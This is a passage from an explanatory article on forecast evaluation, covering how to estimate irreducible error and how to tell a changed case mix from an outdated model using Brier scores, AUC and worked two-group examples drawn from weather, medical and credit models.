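If two patients have identical inputs and only one of them gets an infection, no model using those inputs could have been certain and right about both. The frequency of such disagreements measures the noise. Suppose both cases have a true probability of q and their outcomes are independent. Either the first has the event and the second does not, or the reverse, so the probability that they disagree is

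q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Half of this disagreement rate is q(1 − q), the irreducible error for cases of that kind. Half the average disagreement rate is therefore E[q(1 − q)], the irreducible Brier score.

In the two-group example, pairs disagree 18% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B. With equal groups the average is 34%, and half of that, 0.17, is the estimated irreducible error. If group B grows to three quarters of the cases, disagreement rises to 42% and the estimate to 0.21. If the model has instead lost an input, disagreement stays at 34% and the estimate at 0.17, as long as the analyst has an intact copy of that input. The remaining 0.04 of the model's score is then excess error.

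The idea goes back to Cover and Hart (1967), who studied a classifier that copies the outcome of the most similar past case. With enough data, the most similar case is practically identical, so the classifier's error rate approaches 2q(1 − q). The best possible yes-or-no classifier is wrong with probability r, the smaller of q and 1 − q. Since 2q(1 − q) equals 2r(1 − r), which is at most 2r, copying the nearest neighbour at most doubles the lowest possible error rate. Anderson and Bjarnadottir cite this result in *As good as it gets?* (2024), when reviewing ways to find the limits of prediction. For the Brier score, halving the disagreement rate gives the limit exactly.

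Real data seldom contain identical cases. If the neighbour's true probability is q′ rather than q, half the disagreement rate is the average of q(1 − q) and q′(1 − q′), plus (q − q′)²/2. The extra term is never negative, so imperfect matches usually raise the estimate. If one pair in ten joins a group A case to a group B case, the estimate is 0.178 instead of 0.17. If the matching is no better than random, it is 0.21, the same as outcome uncertainty. The estimate can also be too low, for example when the matched cases are two records of the same patient, whose outcomes agree for reasons the inputs don't capture.

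Close matches become scarce as the number of inputs grows. Meteorologists had this problem when they tried to forecast by finding an analogue, a past day that resembled today, and assuming that similar weather would follow. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this method would need about 10³⁰ years of records. AI weather models forecast skilfully after training on about 40 years, partly because they fit a smooth function to the data instead of looking for a near-identical day. Treating the disagreement between analogues as irreducible error would have made the weather look much less predictable than it is.

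Anderson and Bjarnadottir's use of similar cases tends to err in the other direction, overstating how predictable the outcomes were. They calculate the error of an imaginary model that is given every outcome in advance but has to make similar predictions for similar cases. If two students with the same grades and test scores go on to earn $50,000 and $90,000, they must receive the same salary prediction, so the average error for the pair is at least $20,000. But a student with no close match can receive a perfect prediction, even if luck determined the salary.

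Seeing the outcomes also lowers the error for cases that do have matches. If every case in the two-group example has one identical partner, a squared-error version of the method gives 0.085, half the true irreducible error, because each pair's prediction can be fitted to that pair's two outcomes. The estimate can still be too high if the rule about similar predictions is too strict. In Anderson and Bjarnadottir's tests, the estimated limits were typically within 10% of the true model's performance, but this accuracy isn't guaranteed for other datasets.

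### Known probabilities and repeated labels

If someone can supply the true probability q for each case, the analyst can average q(1 − q) and no matching is needed. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea to estimate the *Bayes error*, the error rate of the best possible yes-or-no classifier, which is the average of the smaller of q and 1 − q. In the two-group example, the Bayes error is 0.30 and the irreducible Brier score is 0.17. These figures are on different scales, so it would be meaningless to subtract the Bayes error from a Brier score or the irreducible Brier score from an error rate.

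The probabilities often come from asking several people to label each case and taking the share who say "yes". With few labellers, this makes the noise look too small. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and three people label the case. They are unanimous a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the average minority share is 0.25 instead of 0.5. For the Brier version, the analyst can correct the average of u(1 − u), where u is the share saying "yes". With m labels per case, this average is too low by a factor of (m − 1)/m, so the analyst divides by that factor. With two labels per case, the corrected figure is again half the disagreement rate.

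Repeated labels can also make the noise look too large. Ishida and colleagues used about 50 labels for each test image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. On four yes-or-no tasks, such as telling animals from artifacts, the Vision Transformer classifier had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. This probably happened because the original labels came partly from the search terms used to find the full-size photographs, while the people who gave the 50 labels saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from those 50, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

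Most forecasts concern events that happen only once, so labeling an outcome repeatedly can't show how uncertain the event was beforehand. But it can show how reliably people record outcomes, which helps to tell noisier outcomes from misrecorded ones. If two people record each case independently and each is wrong one time in eight, they will disagree on about 22% of cases. If both always record the outcome correctly, they will never disagree, however unpredictable the event was.

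### The spread of an ensemble

If an ensemble is realistic, the actual weather behaves like one more member. The *spread*, which is the typical distance of the members from their average, should then match the typical error of that average. Unlike the other estimates, the spread is available before the outcome.

An ensemble's spread can be right on average without being larger on days that are harder to forecast. ECMWF therefore sorts forecasts into equal-sized groups by spread and compares each group's average error with its spread. Haiden and colleagues found that, for the ensembles of several forecasting centres, spread was only a moderately good guide to how error varied one day ahead, but generally a good one six days ahead. A rise in spread is therefore better evidence at the longer range that the weather is hard to forecast.

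The spread also depends on how developers set up the ensemble. ECMWF's upgrade in November 2024 greatly increased the spread of near-surface winds and temperatures, and the centre expects to reduce it somewhat because some members had become too extreme. Someone comparing the spread before and after the upgrade might wrongly conclude that surface weather had become less predictable. Running the same version of the ensemble on both periods would avoid this mistake.

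In seasonal forecasts, the spread can be much too large. *A signal-to-noise paradox in climate science* (Scaife and Smith, 2018) describes ensembles whose average predicts the real climate better than it predicts the ensemble's own members. This is surprising because the model generates those members itself but only approximates the real climate.

The paradox can arise if the model responds too weakly to whatever makes a season predictable. Suppose real winters and the ensemble members have the same total variance, but the predictable signal makes up 36% of it in real winters and 4% in the members. Averaging a large ensemble removes the noise and leaves the signal. The average therefore has a correlation of √0.36 = 0.6 with real winters but only √0.04 = 0.2 with a single member.

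An analyst who relied on the ensemble's spread would estimate the noise at 96% of the variance, when it is really 64%. The ensemble average has a mean squared error of 80% of the variance, and tripling its departures from normal would reduce that to 64%. Comparing the error with the spread would reveal the problem, since the error is smaller, but seasonal forecasters may have only a few decades of winters to compare.

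### The best of many models

Any model's expected error is an upper limit on the irreducible error for its inputs, so testing many models can give a tighter upper limit than one team would find. Researchers tried this on a large scale in the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running survey of American children born around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models for six outcomes, but the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark. Salganik and colleagues also found that the error depended strongly on the family being predicted and only weakly on the technique.

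One of the outcomes was a child's average school grade at age 15. The teams had 12,942 survey variables covering birth to age 9, and the grades of 2,121 children to train on. On children whose grades the teams had not seen, the best model's R² was 0.19, meaning its squared error was 81% of the error from predicting the average grade for everyone. The irreducible error was therefore at most about 81% of the error of that benchmark.

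The teams all trained their models on data from the same 2,121 children, so they could have missed the same patterns. That so many methods predicted the same families poorly therefore does not establish that most of the 81% was noise. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) divide the error into irreducible error and *learning error*, their term for excess error. They point out that a linear model with only 1,000 of the variables and every pairwise interaction would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate. Data on more children would reduce only the learning error. More survey questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because there would be more to learn from the same number of children.

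To find out what the models had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had been far from the prediction. One boy, called Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Surveys that ended at age 9 could not have recorded this. A girl, called Hennessey, had a predicted average of 2.71 and an actual one of 1.25. At age 9 she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, although the two fought physically.

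Both examples count as irreducible error given the survey, although a more detailed question might have helped with Hennessey. The interviews make it plausible that much of the error was irreducible, but Lundberg and colleagues do not estimate how much. They chose the families to help explain large errors, so the sample is not suited to measuring how common each cause is.

### Entropy of a time series

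When the only input is a series' past values, such as weekly counts of a disease, analysts can estimate the series' randomness without building a forecasting model. One measure, *permutation entropy*, uses only how successive values rank by size. The analyst takes every run of, say, three values, notes which of the six possible orderings it has, and counts how often each occurs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy is 1 if all six are equally common and 0 if only one occurs.

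In *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, Scarpino and Petri (2019) applied permutation entropy to outbreak data. Pennekamp and colleagues (2019), in *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series and its potential to guide forecasting*, found that series with higher permutation entropy tended to have larger forecast errors. This supports using the measure to rank series by how hard they are to forecast, but it is not in the same units as a Brier score, so an analyst cannot subtract it from a model's error.

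Short runs can make a series look more random than it is. The series 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7 alternately rises by three and falls by two, so every later value is predictable from the rule. If the series continues indefinitely, runs of three values alternate between two orderings, which gives an entropy of 0.39 instead of zero. Longer runs would capture more complicated rules but need more data. Five values have 120 possible orderings, but a series of 100 weeks contains only 96 runs of five, so even pure noise would look somewhat orderly.

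Other entropy measures give an upper limit on accuracy. Anderson and Bjarnadottir describe a study of mobile-phone locations in which a model correctly predicted 87% of movements, compared with a theoretical limit of 88%. Because the model reached 87%, the true limit must be at least that high, which makes the estimate unusually convincing. The limit applies only to predictions from past locations, so someone with access to the phone owner's calendar might do better.

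### When a better model finds signal in the noise

The main objection to these estimates is that what they treat as noise may be signal that no model has yet found. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), which discusses the work of Lundberg and colleagues, suggests that life outcomes that are hard to predict from one set of inputs may become trivial to predict in future. Fixing the list of inputs keeps new information from changing the estimate, but a better model could still find more signal in the same inputs.

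Meteorologists have long held that forecasts of individual weather systems lose their skill after about two weeks, because tiny errors in the starting conditions grow quickly. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For each of 732 forecasts, they adjusted the starting conditions so that the forecast better fit the weather that actually followed.

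The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. When Vonich and Hakim optimised a smaller set of forecasts over 32 days, some skill lasted for 33 days. They argued that the atmosphere must be at least this predictable at large scales. If so, much of the error that meteorologists had attributed to an unavoidable limit came from imperfect starting conditions.

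However, the adjustments, like Anderson and Bjarnadottir's imaginary model, relied on hindsight, so the remaining error probably underestimates the noise. If the adjusted conditions were simply closer to the truth, they should also have helped other models. They reduced the error of four-day forecasts by 21% in Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the gap may be because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, but the adjustments had probably also compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

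A follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the 30-day result look weaker. Vonich and Hakim kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 forecasts. Its error over ten days fell by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. A separate adjustment for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%. Since changing either the model or the starting conditions could produce a similar fit, the improvement does not show which caused the original error.

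Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts too. GraphCast's gain from the new starting conditions fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. The two models agreed much better, though they could still share errors. Vonich and Hakim write that they are uncertain about their earlier interpretation because they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

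Researchers also estimate the limit of predictability by running a model twice from almost identical starting conditions and measuring how fast the forecasts diverge. The result describes predictability in the model, which may differ from predictability in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny differences grow quickly in physics-based models but slowly in most AI models, and they attribute the slow growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps showed slow growth and was skilful for 9.3 days, while the version with one-hour steps showed much faster growth and was skilful for only 2.0 days. Experiments with the two versions would therefore suggest very different limits for the same atmosphere.

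Forecasts made in real time give firmer evidence that some of what looked like noise was predictable. Haiden and colleagues found that the leading AI models were about a third of a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model in forecast skill, even though ECMWF starts both kinds of model from the same estimate of the current weather. The physics-based model's extra error must therefore have been avoidable. Nobody could have made the 30-day forecasts in advance, so they do not provide the same kind of proof.

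### Changes are often easier to estimate than levels

To explain a rising error, an analyst needs to know how much the irreducible error has changed, and a steady bias in the estimate cancels when she compares two years. Suppose one match in ten is wrong in the two-group example, and the true probability in group A rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The irreducible error rises by 0.035, from 0.17 to 0.205. The nearest-neighbour estimate rises by 0.0315, from 0.178 to 0.2095. The estimate is off by 0.008 for the first year's level but by only 0.0035 for the change.

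The bias does not cancel if it changes between years. If a hospital has far fewer cases this year, the matches will be worse. In the extreme case, where they are no better than random, the estimate rises from 0.178 to 0.21 even though the noise hasn't changed. Using the same number of cases from each year and matching them on the same inputs reduces this problem.

| Estimate | Usual bias in the estimated noise | What can move it when the noise has not changed |
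|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between similar cases | Too high | Fewer cases, or different inputs for matching |
| Repeated labels | Too low with few labellers, too high if they see less than the model does | New labellers or instructions |
| Ensemble spread | Either direction | An upgrade to the ensemble |
| Lowest error among many models | Too high | Better methods or more training data |
| Permutation entropy | Too high with short runs, too low with short series | A longer record, or more frequent measurements |
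| Fit made with hindsight | Too low | More freedom to adjust the fit |

Ishida and colleagues' estimates for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, show why the cause of a change matters. They converted reviewers' scores into probabilities of acceptance and estimated that the best possible predictor would get the decision wrong for 9.6% of papers in 2022 and 8.0% in 2023 (the 95% confidence intervals extend about half a percentage point either side). These error rates depend on the assumption that the conference accepts each paper at random with the probability implied by its scores. If that assumption was equally wrong in both years, decisions probably did become more predictable. But a new scoring scale or a different number of reviewers per paper could also have lowered the estimate.

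Upper and lower limits on the irreducible error can sometimes settle the question even if the bias is not steady. In the two-group example, the model scored 0.17 last year, so the irreducible error that year was at most 0.17. If an estimate that can only be too low is above 0.17 this year, the outcomes must have become noisier, apart from chance variation. If any model using the same inputs, such as one refitted to recent data, has an expected score of 0.17 on this year's cases, noise cannot explain the original model's rise to 0.21.

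## When the mix of cases changes

A model can forecast every probability correctly and still score worse because people have started using it on harder cases. In the two-group example, the Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.21 when group B grows from half of the cases to three quarters. This cause is easier to check than most because the stored inputs and forecasts show what kinds of cases the model received.

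### A lower AUC from a correct model

Hospitals and banks often judge a model by how well it ranks cases. The usual measure is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), which medical researchers also call the c-statistic. For every possible threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of events with forecasts above it against the same share for non-events. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

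Suppose the model scores 200 cases and the number of events in each group is exactly as expected.

| | At first | Harder mix |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in A / B | 100 / 100 | 50 / 150 |
| Cases with the event in A / B | 10 / 50 | 5 / 75 |
| Cases without the event in A / B | 90 / 50 | 45 / 75 |
| Pairs of one event and one non-event | 8,400 | 9,600 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 4,500 | 3,375 |
| Pairs tied | 3,400 | 5,850 |
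| Pairs ranked wrongly | 500 | 375 |

The model ranks a pair correctly when the event is in group B and the non-event in group A, which gives 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs at first. Pairs from the same group are tied. The AUC is therefore

at first: (4,500 + 3,400/2) / 8,400 = 0.74

harder mix: (3,375 + 5,850/2) / 9,600 = 0.66.

The AUC falls mainly because 61% of the pairs are now tied, up from 40%. The AUC depends on how much the cases differ from one another, which is not the same as how hard they are to forecast. If group A had grown to three quarters of the cases instead, the Brier score would have improved to 0.13, but the AUC would have stayed at about 0.73.

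Credit analysts use the *accuracy ratio*, which equals twice the AUC minus 1. *Messung der Trennschärfe von Ratingverfahren* (2003), a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, shows that the two measures contain the same information, so they share this weakness. In the harder mix, the accuracy ratio falls from 0.48 to 0.31. A bank could cause a similar fall by rejecting its riskiest applicants, because the remaining borrowers would be more alike and so harder to rank. The fall might trigger a formal review of the model even though it still gives every borrower the right probability of default.

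### The AUC to expect from new cases

Medical statisticians deal with this by calculating how well a model should do on the new patients if its forecasts are right. *External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposed such benchmark values to separate the effect of case mix from that of incorrect model coefficients. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, 2016) derived a formula for the expected AUC, which it calls the *model-based concordance*.

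The calculation counts a patient with a forecast of 0.3 as 30% of an event and 70% of a non-event, and computes the AUC from these fractions without using outcomes. If the expected AUC changes from one year to the next, the forecasts have changed, normally because the patients have. In the harder mix, the expected AUC is 0.66, the same as the actual AUC.

Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, extend the idea to the whole ROC curve. They start with a correct model that has a single normally distributed input and an AUC of 0.740. If the input varies half as much in a new population, the AUC falls to 0.641, although the forecasts are still correct. It falls just as far if the input varies as much as before but has half the effect on the outcome. The expected AUC falls to 0.641 only in the first case, where the patients have become more alike, and stays at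 0.740 in the second, where the model is out of date.

They also developed models that predict flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, using 1,074 patients from one clinical trial, and tested them on 832 from another. The model for all flare-ups ranked the new patients less well, but the expected curve was close to the original, so the new mix of patients could not explain the decline. The model was also overestimating the new patients' risk. For severe flare-ups, the original, expected and actual curves roughly agreed.

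An unchanged AUC can also hide a problem. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a new population in which patients were more varied but the input had a weaker effect. The median AUC was 0.92 in both populations, so the model seemed to be doing as well as before, but the expected AUC in the new population was 0.96.

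Nieboer and colleagues then used data from one trial to develop a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, and tested it on 14 other studies. The model's AUC in the original trial was 0.71. The table shows four of the tests, along with the AUC of a model refitted to each study's own patients.

| Study | Actual AUC | Expected AUC | AUC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
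| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the patients were more alike, which accounts for most of the fall from 0.71. The patients in HIT I were more varied and should have been easier to rank, so the model's result there is less of a success than it looks. In APOE, the inputs were much more strongly related to death than the model assumed. Refitting did not improve the ranking, but the original model's probabilities were probably not extreme enough.

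A statistical test that compared only the AUCs did badly on these data. It detected a difference between the old and new patients in four of the 14 studies, including SLIN, where the coefficients were not the main problem. It found no difference in the other ten, but Nieboer and colleagues judged that incorrect coefficients had substantially affected the AUC in eight of them.

### How different are the new cases?

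The expected AUC depends on the new patients only through their forecasts. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) recommends first measuring how much the old and new patients differ. It does this with a *membership model*, which uses the original model's inputs and the outcome to predict whether a patient came from the old sample or the new one. If the membership model's AUC is close to 0.5, the samples are nearly indistinguishable. The next steps are to test the original model on the new sample and interpret the result in light of how different the patients were.

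Their example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, developed on 1,295 primary-care patients with an AUC of 0.79. In one new sample, the membership model barely distinguished the new patients from the original ones (AUC 0.56), so the two groups were much alike. The clot model's AUC was 0.76, but its forecasts were too high, since 16% of the new patients had a clot, compared with 22% of the original ones. In two other samples, the membership model distinguished the groups better, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.68. Predicted risks varied more among these patients, and the clot model's AUC rose to 0.82 and 0.85.

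The wider range of patients only partly explains the AUC of 0.85. In that hospital sample, patients' risks differed by more than the model had forecast, so the inputs were also more informative. In the sample with an AUC of 0.82, risks differed by less than forecast, so the wider range of patients is a more convincing explanation there.

Another approach is to weight the new cases so that they resemble the old ones, then score the model on the weighted sample. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, by De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, proposes a version of this for measures such as the AUC. In the harder mix, each group A case would get a weight of 2 and each group B case a weight of ⅔. This restores the equal split, and the Brier score returns to 0.17 and the AUC to 0.74. The weighted scores are calculated from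 real outcomes, so they would still reflect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Weighting cannot restore kinds of case that have disappeared, and if only a few group A cases remained, the result would depend heavily on their outcomes.

### The self-expected Brier score

If a forecast p is right, its excess error is zero, so its expected squared error is p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over all cases is the *self-expected Brier score*, the average score the model would get if all its forecasts were right. In the harder mix it is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.21. The realised score is also 0.21, which correctly suggests that the new cases account for the whole rise.

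But the two scores can also match when the forecasts are wrong. In the miscalibrated case, a fault has raised the forecasts to 0.3 and 0.7, while the true probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.5. Both forecasts give p(1 − p) = 0.21, and the realised score is 0.21 again. To see why, take a case with true probability q and subtract its self-expected score from its expected score:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) − p(1 − p) = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

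The factor (1 − 2p) is positive for forecasts below 0.5 and negative for forecasts above it. Overestimating by 0.2 therefore contributes −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08 in group A and −0.2 × −0.4 = +0.08 in group B. The model's forecasts imply a score of 0.21 in both groups, but group A scores better (0.13) and group B scores worse (0.29). If the groups are equal in size, the two differences cancel.

The analyst should therefore also look at a calibration curve, or reliability diagram. Here it would show that the event happened in 10% of cases forecast at 0.3 and in 50% of those forecast at 0.7.

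The next table compares expected and realised scores for six situations from the two-group example. In the last two, the model is frozen and still forecasts 0.1 and 0.5.

| Situation | Self-expected Brier score | Realised Brier score | Expected AUC | Realised AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Harder mix | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Miscalibration | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
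| Broken input | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noisier outcomes in A | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Relationship moved | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The AUC reveals the miscalibration that the Brier comparison misses. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated if its expected and actual ROC curves are the same and its average forecast equals the event rate. Both conditions are necessary, because raising every forecast's odds by the same factor can leave the two curves very close together.

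None of the checks, including the calibration curve, detects the broken input, because the forecasts and outcomes look just like those for a population of identical patients. Only an intact copy of the inputs would show that the patients were as varied as before.

The Brier scores in the last two rows differ by 0.04, but the excess errors differ by 0.08. Excess error is 0.005 when outcomes become noisier in group A and 0.085 when the relationship moves. Most of the excess error in the last row is in group B, where the forecast is 0.5. At that forecast the factor (1 − 2p) is zero, so a mistake does not change the Brier score.

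Similar Brier scores also hid miscalibration in a model that predicts radiation pneumonitis, a lung inflammation caused by radiotherapy. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports a Brier score of 0.215 and an AUC of 0.708 for the patients used to develop the model, and 0.207 and 0.718 for 100 patients from elsewhere. Yet the model clearly overestimated the new patients' risk. The correction it needed implies that a forecast of 50% should have been about 26%. Only 25% of the new patients developed the condition, so a constant forecast of 25% would have scored 0.1875, better than the model's 0.207.

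### Estimates made before the outcomes arrive

A lender may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers default, but an analyst can calculate the self-expected Brier score and the expected AUC as soon as the model has scored the new cases, because both use only the forecasts. The analyst can also calculate an expected error rate from the forecasts. If the model answers "yes" to cases with a forecast of 0.9, it should be right 90% of the time.

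These estimates depend on the forecasts still being calibrated, so they can reflect a change in the mix of cases but not a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes. In the last two rows of the table, the estimate would stay at 0.17 while the real score rose to 0.21, and the analyst would not see the rise until the outcomes arrived.

An analyst who doubts the calibration can instead average last year's measured error for each kind of case, weighted by this year's mix. This allows for mistakes the model was already making, but assumes that the probability of the event for each kind of case has not changed. Statisticians call a change in only the inputs' distribution *covariate shift*. In *label shift*, the event becomes more or less common, but the people who have it look the same as before, and so do the people who don't. An example is a disease that spreads without changing its symptoms.

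The choice between these assumptions can make a large difference. Suppose group B grows to 75% of cases and no outcomes are available yet. Under covariate shift, the true probabilities are still 0.1 and 0.5, and the model's Brier score should be 0.21. Under label shift, group B can only have grown because the event became more common. At first, 5/6 of the cases with the event and 5/14 of those without it were in group B. For group B to reach 75%, the base rate b must satisfy

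(5/6)b + (5/14)(1 − b) = 0.75,

which gives b = 0.825. The true probabilities are then 0.55 in group A and about 0.92 in group B, and the model's score is 0.30. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that this is a general problem. The same old data and new inputs are compatible with both errors, so any method that is right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and the reverse.

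More flexible methods still rely on assumptions about the change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the outcomes to shift together with only a few of the inputs, and proves that such a shift can be identified from the new data.

A data error can also look like a change in population. Suppose the two groups are still the same size, but an error records half of the group A cases as group B. The inputs now appear to be 25% A and 75% B, as in the harder mix, and the Brier score is again 0.21. Correcting the records would bring the score back to 0.17, which isn't possible in the harder mix because its records are already correct.

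*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this problem. The method takes older data with known outcomes and reproduces in it both the change in population and the observed data faults. It then estimates the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the population change and the data faults separately generally improved both estimates. The method should help with faults that someone has noticed, such as a field that is suddenly blank. How it would help with the misrecorded group A cases is less clear, because they look like ordinary entries.

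### Dividing a change between inputs and outcomes

Once the outcomes are known, an analyst can estimate how much of a change in the score came from the mix of cases and how much from a change in outcomes for the same inputs. Both can happen at once. If group B grows to three quarters of the cases and the true probability in group A rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the frozen model's Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.23.

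How the 0.06 rise divides between the mix and the outcomes depends on which the analyst changes first. Changing either one alone would raise the score by 0.04. Together these come to 0.08, more than the actual rise, because the higher error in group A adds less to the score once that group has shrunk. If the analyst changes the mix first, the mix accounts for 0.04 of the rise and the outcomes for 0.02, and reversing the order swaps these figures.

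Zhang and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Here it assigns 0.03 to each factor. Their method reweights the available data to estimate what the score would be if only some factors had changed. It can include more than two factors, so an analyst could, for example, separate changes in patients' ages from changes in their test results.

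Cai and colleagues avoid the question of order by comparing outcomes on a shared mix of cases, which gives most weight to the kinds that are common in both periods. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs, much as Debray and colleagues do with their membership model. An old case then gets a weight equal to the probability that a case with its inputs is new, and a new case gets the probability that it is old. In the example, group A makes up about 36% of the shared mix. The method splits the change in error into three terms:

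1. the change in error from moving the old cases to the shared mix, which is large if hard but familiar cases have become more common
2. the change in error on the shared mix when the old outcomes are replaced by the new ones
3. the change in error from moving from the shared mix to the new cases, which is large if the model does badly on kinds of case that used to be rare or absent.

In the example, these terms are about 0.023, 0.029 and 0.009. The mix of cases therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the rise, which is close to the Shapley result.

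Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use US census data to predict whether a person has a job, and on models that classify land use in satellite images. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost to each term.

| Old data → new data | Harder familiar cases | Changed outcomes | Rare or unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
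| Jobs: people aged 25 or under → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Jobs: too many people aged 25 or under → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images: before 2013 → 2016 onwards, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images: the same periods, training to hide the change | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the jobs tests, the researchers created each problem deliberately, and the method identified it correctly. The results also suggested useful remedies. Adding education to the West Virginia model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. For the model trained only on young people, training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. Where young people were merely overrepresented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

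The West Virginia result also shows that a large outcome term does not necessarily mean that the world works differently in the new setting. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia. Because education was not among the model's inputs, people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. The size of the outcome term, like that of irreducible error, depends on which inputs the model uses.

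The satellite results show this dependence more clearly. Both classifiers lost about seven points over the same years, but the method attributed the standard classifier's loss to changes in the inputs and most of the second classifier's loss to changed outcomes. The analysis used each classifier's internal summary of an image as the inputs. The second classifier had learned summaries that made old and new images hard to tell apart, so little of its loss could count as a change in inputs. An analyst who retrains a model and splits the error using its new internal summaries could therefore get a different diagnosis of the same events. Using the original inputs every year avoids this problem.

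The method compares two datasets at a time and needs some overlap between them, because it can't compare outcomes for a kind of case that appears in only one. It also works only for measures that average a separate error for each case, such as the Brier score or accuracy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes another method for explaining why a model performs differently in a new setting. That method works with any classifier that uses tabular data.

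None of these divisions shows whether a better model could recover the loss. The frozen model's score rises by 0.04 both when the relationship changes and when outcomes in group A become noisier, and the whole rise counts as changed outcomes. A model that learned the new probabilities would lower the score by 0.085 in the first case but by only 0.005 in the second.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) uses simulations to separate the effect of changed case difficulty from the effect of outdated forecasts. The simulations include an "oracle" that uses the true probabilities in the new population. Its accuracy and AUC changed as the population shifted, even though its forecasts were never out of date. The older models were affected by both the changed difficulty and their own outdated forecasts. Outside a simulation, the true probabilities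 are unknown, so the nearest substitute for the oracle is a model refitted to recent data.

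## Whether retraining recovers the lost accuracy

A *refitted model* is the same kind of model trained again on recent data. If it predicts this year's outcomes better than the old model does, the old model was out of date. If it does no better, the outcomes have probably become harder to predict. Comparing the two models splits a rise in error into two parts:

**total rise = [old model on new data − new model on new data] + [new model on new data − old model on old data].**

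Each score must come from cases the scored model did not train on. The first bracket estimates how out of date the old model is, and the second estimates how much harder the outcomes have become.

Suppose that every true probability in the two-group example becomes 0.3, but the model still forecasts 0.1 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Every forecast is now off by 0.2, so the expected Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25. A refitted model would forecast 0.3 for every case and score 0.21. The first bracket is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04 and the second is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, so retraining would recover half of the lost accuracy.

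| What happened | Old model, old data | Old model, new data | Refitted model, new data | First bracket | Second bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true probabilities become 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Harder mix | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 |
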